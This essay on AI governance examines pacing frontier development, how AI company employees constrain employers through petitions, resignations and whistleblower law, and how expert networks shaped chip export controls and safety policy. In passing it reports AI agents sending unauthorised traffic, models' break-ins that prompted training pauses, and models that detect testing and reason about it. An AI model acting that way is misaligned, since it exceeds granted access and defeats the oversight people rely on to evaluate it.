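Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland believes that getting the risks that low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that America is serious, then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he thinks American companies should resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely.

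Amodei's own figures make it hard to rely on American companies alone. In September he wanted an extra year or two for safety work, but wrote that democracies cannot safely slow down by more than their lead over China. In November he put that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. He hopes that limits on chip exports will preserve it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that a slowdown might use up less of the lead than it seems to, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal.

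Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait for every new model would postpone superintelligence by about four months. The United States could therefore adopt that rule without an agreement with China and probably keep its lead, but the delay would be well short of the year or two Amodei wants.

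## How employees constrain AI companies

The head of an AI company needs hundreds of specialists to train a model, and if enough of them refuse, the work stops regardless of what shareholders or rivals want. Staff can also act within days, and they often see a danger before regulators do.

### Why researchers have bargaining power

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, which a venture capitalist wrote in early 2025, attributes this power to supply and demand. An ordinary software company can choose among thousands of people for most jobs, but the paper reports an AI specialist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. Training more people takes years, because the work can require a doctorate and experience with very large clusters of chips. Standout researchers were earning $5 million or more a year. A few months later, Altman said Meta had offered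 some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

The figure of 100 is one person's guess, and the author accepts that the number has grown. The pay is better evidence, since companies do not offer such sums to people they can easily replace. Close competition makes it hard for a chief executive to slow down, but it also makes her researchers harder to ignore, because any who leave may take their knowledge to a rival only a few months behind.

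Employees' power over AI companies has limits. Brookings notes that probably no single employee can stop a release, that executives control the budgets, and that people with similar ideas often replace those who resign. A researcher who moves to a rival may do the same work there, so a threat to leave can change one company's policy without slowing the field.

### Exit, voice and common knowledge

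In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave (exit) or try to change it from within (voice). Managers listen more when they believe that the people complaining might leave. But exit also weakens voice, because those who care most may go first. AI employees have used tactics that run from voice to exit:

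| Tactic | What the company may lose | Main risk to the employee |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a petition | Reputation and goodwill | A name as a troublemaker |
| Refusing to work on a project | Time on that project | Dismissal |
| Leaking | Control of its secrets | Dismissal and a lawsuit |
| Resigning in public | A researcher and some reputation | Salary and unvested shares |
| Founding a rival | Staff, knowledge and customers | Years spent on a company that may fail |

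Silicon Valley employees have long left companies to found rivals. Eight left Shockley Semiconductor in 1957 to found Fairchild, much as Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Such departures can pressure the old employer to improve, but they also add a competitor to the AI race.

The other tactics work better when many people join in, but employees often don't know how many colleagues agree with them. Suppose 400 of a company's 1,000 researchers want it to drop a project, and each would refuse to work on the project if at least 300 others refused too. If each guesses that only 100 colleagues agree, nobody refuses.

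Even if each of the 400 privately learns the true number, that may not be enough, because a researcher who thinks her colleagues still believe the old figure will expect them to keep working. The number has to become common knowledge, meaning everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A public list of signatures makes it common knowledge, so a petition can make a later refusal possible even if it contains no threat.

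### Google and military work

In 2018, Google was helping the US Department of Defense use AI to analyse drone footage under a programme called Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In October it withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles.

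The employees had won most of what they wanted from Google, but they did not stop Maven. The Pentagon turned to other contractors, including the data company Palantir. Google won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract in 2022, and in February 2025 it dropped its pledge on weapons.

By April 2024, Google had become tougher with protesters. That month, employees held sit-ins at its offices in New York and California against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google dismissed about 50 people, by the organisers' count, and kept the contract. The next month, about 200 people at Google DeepMind, roughly 5 per cent of its staff, signed a letter asking it to end its military work. *Time* magazine reported in August that they had received no meaningful response.

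Far fewer people took part than in 2018, and Google had cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023, so its staff had more reason to worry about their own. Giving in would also have cost more than it did over the Maven contract, which managers had told staff was worth only about $9 million.

### The letter that restored Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. The threat was credible because Microsoft had said it would hire all of them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

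This is the clearest case of employees deciding what happened at an AI company, and they used their power to defend a chief executive against the board that was supposed to restrain him. The board had a formal veto, but it could not run the company without staff. As in the earlier power-index example, the staff's support made the chief executive more powerful.

Employees had a financial reason to sign. A planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion would have let them sell some of their shares, and Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. But money may not have been the main reason. The board gave very little explanation for removing him, and many employees reasonably feared that the company would collapse.

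A public letter also exposes the people who do not sign it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who refused, later lost his job. Mowshowitz warns in *OpenAI #8* that only Aschenbrenner's side of the story is available, so it would be wrong to assume OpenAI punished him for refusing. Still, when nine in ten colleagues have signed, the rest have to consider how refusing will look. Some of the 700 signatories may therefore have been less committed than they appeared, and at least one changed their mind after learning more.

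### The right to warn

Six months later, a much smaller group won a change in the opposite direction. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused although he stood to lose nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after media coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

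In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* counts 11 signatories from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. In the letter, which VentureBeat printed in full, they asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards and regulators, and not to punish people who go public when other channels fail. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan then questioned OpenAI about its whistleblower protections.

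Thirteen people could not have stopped OpenAI's work by leaving. Kokotajlo had succeeded because OpenAI's exit terms were embarrassing to defend and easy to drop. Employees have a harder time winning changes that would cost a company money or slow it down. Platformer describes a pattern in which executives set up a safety or ethics team, lose interest as commercial pressure grows, and gradually cut its funding. The pattern ends with employees protesting publicly and the company dissolving the team, saying its work is now everyone's responsibility.

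Former employees can also work through officials who have legal power. In 2025, several of them wrote an open letter and filed a court brief opposing OpenAI's plan to end its non-profit's control of the company, as Fortune reported. The company needed to restructure by the end of the year to receive all of a $40 billion investment. In May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it said the non-profit would keep control. The attorneys general probably mattered most because they could have blocked the plan, but the former employees gave them insiders' arguments against it.

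### The July 2026 statement

*Pacing the Frontier* was a much larger effort. Stan (2026) reported on 28 July, in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, that it had 1,134 signatories, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The count soon reached 1,171.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. It says society might need more time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone at once. The signatories' one request was therefore that the US government support international work on the technical methods and rules that would let the world deliberately slow automated AI development.

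The request that AI company employees signed set no date and made no threats against employers, and a person could sign it while believing that nobody should slow down yet. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstated the request by describing it as urging the government to slow AI down.

Many of the signatories were executives, including Amodei and three other Anthropic co-founders in senior posts (Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Chris Olah), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta AI's chief scientist, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Their signatures made it safer for junior staff to sign. But employees were hardly restraining their bosses, since the bosses agreed and the demand was made of someone else.

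John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. He wanted companies to start designing these before the government got involved. His reason also fits the 400 researchers above, since the statement let researchers at rival companies see that more than 1,000 of their counterparts shared the worry.

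Events after the statement give mixed evidence of employees' influence. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that more than 1,300 people had signed by September, and links staff concern to the summer's pauses in training. But the models' break-ins are enough to explain those pauses without the petition. On 28 August, a month after the statement, OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than its best public one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September.

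### One resignation and three dismissals

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic after four months. In a post that soon had over 115 million views, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not taken the stakes to heart, while Anthropic's staff understood them but were racing to be first because they trusted no rival to be as careful. He urged other researchers to demand different conditions.

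Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, he told Axios, so he had nothing to gain from making the company sound powerful. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also reports that he still held shares in OpenAI. That is a weak reason to doubt him, since he criticised both companies and a general slowdown could cost OpenAI money. Despite the attention he received, his evidence was limited. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, and was predicting that pressure to race would lead to skipped steps.

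Anthropic could easily manage without Coxon, a recent recruit, so his resignation mattered mainly as publicity. Two senior colleagues who stayed made the resignation harder to dismiss. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that employees in more senior roles are more worried. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) presented the three as going public together. Amodei published his call for pacing four days after Coxon resigned, but he had already signed the July statement and gave other reasons for the call.

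About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the attack independently.

OpenAI said publicly that it fired the AI safety researchers because "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company said a thorough investigation had found a pattern of misconduct, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not publish the specific violations.

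The three safety researchers OpenAI fired gave different accounts of what the company had told them, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak said OpenAI had objected, verbally and without details, to how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI told her she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, in a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about monitoring the Astra model to a news site. They also wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before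 sharing it in work with other companies.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. Both could be partly right, because a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. Either way, employees who do not know which actions got their colleagues fired may avoid all contact with outside evaluators, even contact that the company allows. The three said this was already happening, although they have an interest in saying so.

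### When staff restrain a company and when they push it on

Employees have been most successful when a concession would harm the company much less than losing them. Google could give up Project Maven, and OpenAI could give up its terms for departing employees, without changing their main business. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff, largest investor and chief executive all wanted the business to continue, and only the board opposed them.

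Slowing development of the most capable models is a harder demand, because it affects the main business and the value of employees' own shares. Unvested shares also make it expensive to leave. Once employees can sell their shares, the wealth may instead make it easier to resign. Axios notes that researchers who left other companies over safety did so after years of work, presumably with their shares already vested.

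If the most worried researchers keep resigning, fewer employees will be left to support the next internal petition, as Hirschman's argument implies. Marks's remark about senior staff suggests that this has not happened at Anthropic, but it also shows that worry alone achieves little. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Employees who accept that reasoning may think AI could kill everyone and still believe they are helping by staying and working fast.

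### What whistleblower laws protect

Laws can make it less costly to speak up, but they mostly cover reports to officials and managers:

| Law | Who is protected | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Employees | Breaches of the law. Certain safety staff can also report catastrophic risks that break no law |
| European Union, since August 2026 | Employees, contractors and suppliers | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act |
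| US federal bill, still pending in August 2026 | Employees (one version adds contractors) | Also a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security |

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The full definition, in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, covers only certain causes, such as weapons of mass destruction and models that escape control. An employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face attack might therefore have had no protection unless she could also point to a breach of the law.

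LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies other weaknesses. When no law has been broken, only people responsible for dealing with serious safety incidents are protected if they report a catastrophic risk, and it is unclear who those people are. Contractors and outside evaluators have no protection, although companies rely on both to test models. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, even for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

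An employee can do better by suing. Under the text on FindLaw, she has to show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Judges deciding whether to order temporary relief must consider whether the dismissal would frighten her colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, give anyone who makes a report monthly updates on the company's response, and normally show the reports to directors every quarter.

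The Californian law protects employees who report to certain listed recipients, and the list does not include METR, journalists or the public. So the law probably would not have protected Coxon's post, or Korbak if OpenAI dismissed him for what he told METR. The law also stops companies from using contracts to block reports to the authorities, but it does not clearly forbid a promise like the one Kokotajlo refused to sign.

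The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure tool that people working with AI providers can use to report possible violations. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The directive applies to contractors and suppliers as well as employees, though, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, some member states may be slow to implement it.

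Sayidali and colleagues prefer the standard in Senator Chuck Grassley's federal bill because many AI dangers are not yet illegal. They also describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Almost nobody outside the company can establish the real reason in such a case, so even a good law may not reassure employees deciding whether to speak up.

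### What automated research could change

Employees can constrain an AI company only while it needs them. Suppose half of a company's researchers walk out. If people do all the research, output falls by half. If AI agents do 80 per cent of the work and can carry on alone, output falls by only a tenth. But if a person must still choose every experiment and check the result, output could fall by half even with agents doing most of the work, because they would have to wait for the remaining researchers.

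Partial automation could therefore make the remaining researchers more powerful for a time. Fifty people whom nobody can replace would find it easier to agree on a demand than 1,000 would. The company would also find it easier to select 50 loyal people and pay them well. Once AI could do their work too, a threat to leave would mean little. (Rulers who can replace soldiers and officials with AI would gain a similar freedom.)

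The evidence so far does not show that employees have lost their bargaining power. Amodei still relies on job candidates' choices to spread good practice, and Anthropic's transfers of technical staff to safety work suggest that it still needs people for that work. OpenAI's dismissal of three people does not prove that employees have lost power, since Google dismissed many more in 2024, when AI did much less of the research.

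The evidence is clearer that employees are losing track of what happens inside their companies, and whistleblower laws cannot help with a danger that no employee has recognised. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Coxon told Axios that models now detect when someone is testing them and reason about it.

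Employees who want lasting influence could bargain for formal rights now, while their skills are scarce. Brookings suggests a staff representative on the board, or works councils that executives must consult. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line without being punished. A company could give its safety staff the same right to stop a training run, but it will have less reason to agree once it can do the research without them.

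## How small expert networks shaped early AI safety policy

In the early 2020s, a few dozen researchers, advisers and advocates wrote much of the first AI safety policy in the United States and Britain. Many of them knew one another, and several had the same funder.

### Two theories of expert influence

The political scientist John Kingdon set out the better-known theory in 1984. He described three largely independent streams: problems that compete for officials' attention, proposals that specialists develop, and political conditions such as elections and the public mood. Policy can change when someone brings the three together during a short opening, or "policy window". Kingdon called the people who do this "policy entrepreneurs". They spend time, money or reputation to push a prepared policy through. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces the theory to older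 work on how people in organisations often have a favourite solution before they have a problem to attach it to.

Officials' attention tends to move on before anyone can draft a proposal from scratch, and Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that most openings for policy change close unused. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance each year of an opening that lasts one month. A group that keeps a finished proposal ready for four years has a 68 per cent chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of getting at least one opening. A group that starts writing only when an opening appears, and needs six months to finish, will miss every one. A finished proposal is not enough by itself. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2017) also stresses framing the problem and acting when policymakers have a motive to listen.

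Kingdon's theory is easy to apply too loosely. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, found 334 articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022 and cites an earlier review's complaint that researchers use the same terms without agreeing on what they mean. Once a policy has passed, almost any recent event can look like the policy window that let it pass, so proposals that were prepared but failed are also important evidence.

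Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expert influence, describes officials who do not understand a technical problem well enough to know their own interests. They turn to what he calls an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a policy goal. These experts can make their influence last by taking government posts. Haas also accepts that expert influence has limits. One study in the same issue, on economists who planned the post-war economy, found that experts could agree only in areas removed from political fights.

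If Kingdon is right, a proposal can sit unused for a long time and then pass because of a largely unrelated event. If Haas is right, experts should have most influence when officials are unsure and the experts agree, and little when famous experts contradict each other. The experts need not agree on everything. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American arms-control community, which included scientists who worked on the nuclear test ban, consisted of several factions that shared common ground against their rivals.

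### The chip export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the US government restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* lists the technical limits, which few politicians could have chosen without help. For example, the limits applied to factories making logic chips at 16 to 14 nanometres or below.

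Much of the preparation took place at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, by CSET researchers Khan and Flynn (2020), argued that China could build advanced chip factories only if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands kept selling it the machinery. The two researchers also promoted the idea to trade specialists, and Export Compliance Daily (2020) quoted Flynn recommending narrow controls that would spare Chinese civilian users. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* proposed combining export controls with subsidies and research funding at home.

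Several of these people joined the Biden White House in 2021. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), CSET's director, Jason Matheny, took a senior technology post, and his colleague Tarun Chhabra ran technology policy at the National Security Council. Saif Khan joined too. Ben Buchanan, another member of the group, says in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that in 2019 and 2020 they had worked out the theory that computing power largely determines how capable AI becomes. A 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues gave them evidence for it. The theory is close to what Haas means by a shared belief about causes, and the group brought it into a government where few other officials were thinking about AI at all.

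Even so, they needed more than a year and a half. The NSC's top committee approved their strategy in summer 2021, and they had a first plan for the controls by late that year. But the Treasury objected that China would catch up anyway, and that it was better to keep China dependent on American technology. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, leaned toward the same view, and Nvidia lobbied hard against the controls. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, supported the group, and Biden eventually took its side. Then Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. China reacted with a burst of military activity, which one official told Carnegie "enabled us to pull the trigger".

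The timing fits Kingdon's theory, since the plan was on hold for months until a crisis over Taiwan, not AI, made it easier to act. Haas's theory better explains the content of the plan. But the Treasury disagreed about strategy as well as facts, and expertise alone could not settle that disagreement.

Without this group, the United States would probably still have imposed some controls. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts that the first Trump administration had already restricted sales to particular Chinese firms, notably Huawei. The Pentagon was also worried about the Chinese military's progress. But it seems much less likely that the government would have restricted a whole class of chips nearly two months before ChatGPT came out. Most of the evidence comes from participants, who may exaggerate their own importance, but the Treasury's opposition supports their account because it shows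 that other senior officials in the same government, facing the same rival, would have chosen something milder.

The experts also made technical mistakes. The 2022 rules covered chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more, so Nvidia designed versions for China that stayed below that speed, as CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes. The government restricted those a year later, using a measure that Buchanan says it should have chosen at the start. It also negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese over chipmaking machinery, which Khan and Flynn had considered crucial, instead of imposing a blanket ban. Buchanan's interviewer pointed to a chart in which exports of chipmaking equipment roughly doubled after the controls began.

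The second Trump administration loosened controls on chip exports. Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, reports that the administration approved huge chip sales to Chinese companies. By July 2026, members of Congress were trying to add three bills to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The bills would give Congress more oversight of chip exports, require location trackers on some chips and restrict chipmaking equipment.

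A new opening came in November, when allegations emerged that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that this made the bills more likely to pass (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). Huang resigned, but Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later after Trump vouched for him. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) took the policy entrepreneur's view of the scandal.

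Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle to the chip export bills, and his refusal alone could have stopped them. He agreed on 3 December to attach them to a defence bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The bills would ban sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, but the government could still approve sales of the older H200 case by case. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes a Brookings scholar who thinks Trump would have to sign a defence bill because he wants the military spending in it. If so, the chip bills will become law partly because of spending unrelated to chips.

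### Britain's taskforce and the Bletchley summit

In April 2023, Rishi Sunak's government promised £100 million for an AI taskforce, partly to build Britain's own AI capabilities. In June, Sunak chose the investor Ian Hogarth to run it. Two months earlier, Hogarth had written in the *Financial Times* that the race to "God-like AI" had to slow down. He shifted the taskforce's focus to testing models for dangerous abilities, hired academic researchers and put the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano on its advisory board. Matt Clifford, another investor, and the diplomat Jonathan Black prepared an international summit.

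The group had a worked-out idea, though not a finished law. In 2021, Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark (by then a co-founder of Anthropic) had proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure AI systems. The chance to act on this idea came with the release of ChatGPT, a public statement by leading researchers and executives that AI could cause human extinction, and Sunak's wish to give Britain a leading role. The government funded the taskforce, although some outside groups that worked with it had grants from Open Philanthropy.

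At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Leading companies also agreed, without any legal obligation, to let governments test new models. Britain's AI taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Sunak had promised the taskforce's funding before he appointed Hogarth to lead it, so Britain would probably have had some AI body without Hogarth. But that body might well have spent more on building AI and less on testing it for catastrophic risks.

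Labour kept the institute after winning power in July 2024. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, put more emphasis on crime and national security, and dropped work on bias. The institute was still operating in late 2026, but Labour had not passed its promised law on the most powerful models. The summits changed more than the institute did. The 2025 Paris summit concentrated on investment and adoption, and neither Britain nor the United States signed its declaration.

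### The 2023 executive order

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. Its main safety provision required companies to tell the government about training runs that used more than 10²⁶ calculations and to share the results of their safety tests. Buchanan, by then Biden's special adviser on AI, worked on the order with the deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed. Matheny had left to run the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises government. Politico reported that RAND had helped shape the order and had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year.

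Much of the policy content was ready. Matheny had recommended reporting rules to the Senate in spring 2023, and in July the White House had persuaded seven companies to promise voluntary safety tests. Congress also left room for the president to act. In September, when attention to AI was very high, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a plan for licensing advanced models, but it did not have enough votes to become law.

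Biden would very likely have signed some order on AI without these advisers, since his administration had published principles on discrimination and privacy in 2022. But the order seems less likely to have included the reporting threshold without people who already believed that computing power was the best early sign of danger.

In 2024, the Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. His administration also renamed the American AI Safety Institute, founded alongside the order, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some of the order's effects may have lasted. Buchanan says the government probably hired more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024 to build its AI expertise, though he does not say how many stayed. Trump's voluntary 2026 order revived part of the idea.

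### California's two attempts

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded. Congress's inaction had left room for a state bill, and both houses of the legislature passed it by large margins. But experts were divided. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill, while the equally prominent researchers Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun opposed it, as did OpenAI, Meta, Google and Nancy Pelosi. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

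Haas's theory fits the veto well, because Newsom could find an eminent scientist to support either decision. It also fits his next step, which was to ask Li and two other academics to lead a panel on AI policy. In June 2025 the panel recommended transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener expanded a narrower bill, SB 53, to follow much of this advice. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

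| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one | Publish and follow one |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Maximum fine | A share of the model's training cost, if serious harm results | $1 million per violation |

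Wiener and his allies kept the subject under discussion, but they had to give up the provisions that would have cost companies the most. Without their efforts, California would probably have passed a similar law later, if at all. The large developers already published most of what SB 53 requires, and New York legislators were working on their own bill. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but SB 53 took effect the next month and still applied in late 2026.

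### The criticism of philanthropic money

Open Philanthropy's grants play some part in all four cases, and critics have objected to this influence since 2023. A Politico investigation, summarised in Fortune (2023), found that the organisation was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict companies sooner.

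Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight called it a conflict of interest for them to work on policies in which their funder had a stake, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon replied that it does not pursue particular policies or screen fellows for their views. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends the institute to donors, says every fellow who finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. Supporters count that as a success, but it can also prolong the influence that critics object to.

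Horizon's reply does not fully answer the criticism, because a fellowship can accept people of every opinion and still shift the agenda by paying for staff on only one subject. But the extra staff have not given the network control of Congress, which had passed no general AI safety law by early December 2026.

Attention to catastrophic risks did not push other subjects out of Biden's executive order, which ran to more than 100 pages and covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. The complaint that this attention narrowed the agenda fits the Bletchley summit better. More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and academics wrote to Sunak that the summit marginalised the people AI was already affecting.

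Critics can also point to officials' later jobs. Chhabra is now head of national security policy at Anthropic, according to ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, and the chip controls he helped design hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. This is a reason to examine his current advice carefully, but it is weak evidence about his motives in office, because he formed his views at CSET before Anthropic existed.

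### Why some policies lasted

| Policy | Legal form | After a change of government |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Agency rules | Loosened but still in force |
| Britain's AI institute | Government body with no law of its own | Kept and renamed |
| 2023 executive order | Presidential order | Revoked |
| SB 53 | State law | Not yet tested, as Newsom leaves office in January 2027 |

The same administration issued the chip controls and the executive order, some of the same people worked on both, and a new president could undo either without Congress. Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office but kept most of the controls. Party support most likely explains the difference. Republicans had campaigned against the order, but Trump's first administration had begun restricting Chinese technology companies, and many Republicans in Congress wanted to go further.

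That support did not protect every detail of the export controls. In 2025, *Hard Then, Harder Now* described early signs that Trump was expanding them. But that May his administration dropped Biden's last and broadest chip rule, and it later approved the sales to Chinese companies. Congress is now trying to write limits into law, which a president would find harder to reverse.

Wider public support explains much less. Few voters knew about the chip controls, and poll results on SB 1047 depended heavily on who wrote the question. Surveys conducted for its supporters found large majorities in favour, while one for the California Chamber of Commerce found more people against it than for it. It mattered more whether the other party, or at least one large company, could accept the policy.

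These cases are good evidence that a few decisive actors shaped the content of policy. A handful of people decided that the first American controls would target computing power, and one appointment helped turn a British technology fund into a testing laboratory. But individual members were often replaceable. At least five people in the White House shared a conviction about chips, so losing one would probably have changed little. The group was much harder to replace, because hardly anyone else had a plan ready.

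A few dozen people largely settled the wording of these policies, so Segerie's estimate that political will depends on the beliefs of 100 to 1,000 people looks too high for that stage. The estimate looks too low for the policies' survival, which depended on two parties, several large companies and the winner of the next election.

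## When heads of government and officials overrule companies

A president can act on a company directly, without waiting for anyone to draft a new rule. In 2026, American officials cut off much of Anthropic's government business, ended public access to two of its models and delayed a launch by OpenAI, all without a new law from Congress. Officials have five main tools:

| Tool | What officials do | What weakens it |
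|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Stop buying from a company | The company may have plenty of other customers |
| Security designation | Bar a company as a supplier, which may also scare off its other customers | Courts can suspend it |
| Export licence | Require permission before foreigners can use a model | Rival models may stay on sale |
| Request backed by implied force | Ask a company that knows the other tools exist | The company can refuse |
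| Control of access | Help decide who may use a model first | Officials need companies to show them models early |

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In July 2025, Anthropic won a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense. The company would not let the department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, and its head, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree.

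Amodei refused. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage or spying. Hegseth also said military contractors could no longer do any business with Anthropic, which went further than procurement law seemed to allow. Within about a day, OpenAI agreed to its own contract for classified work.

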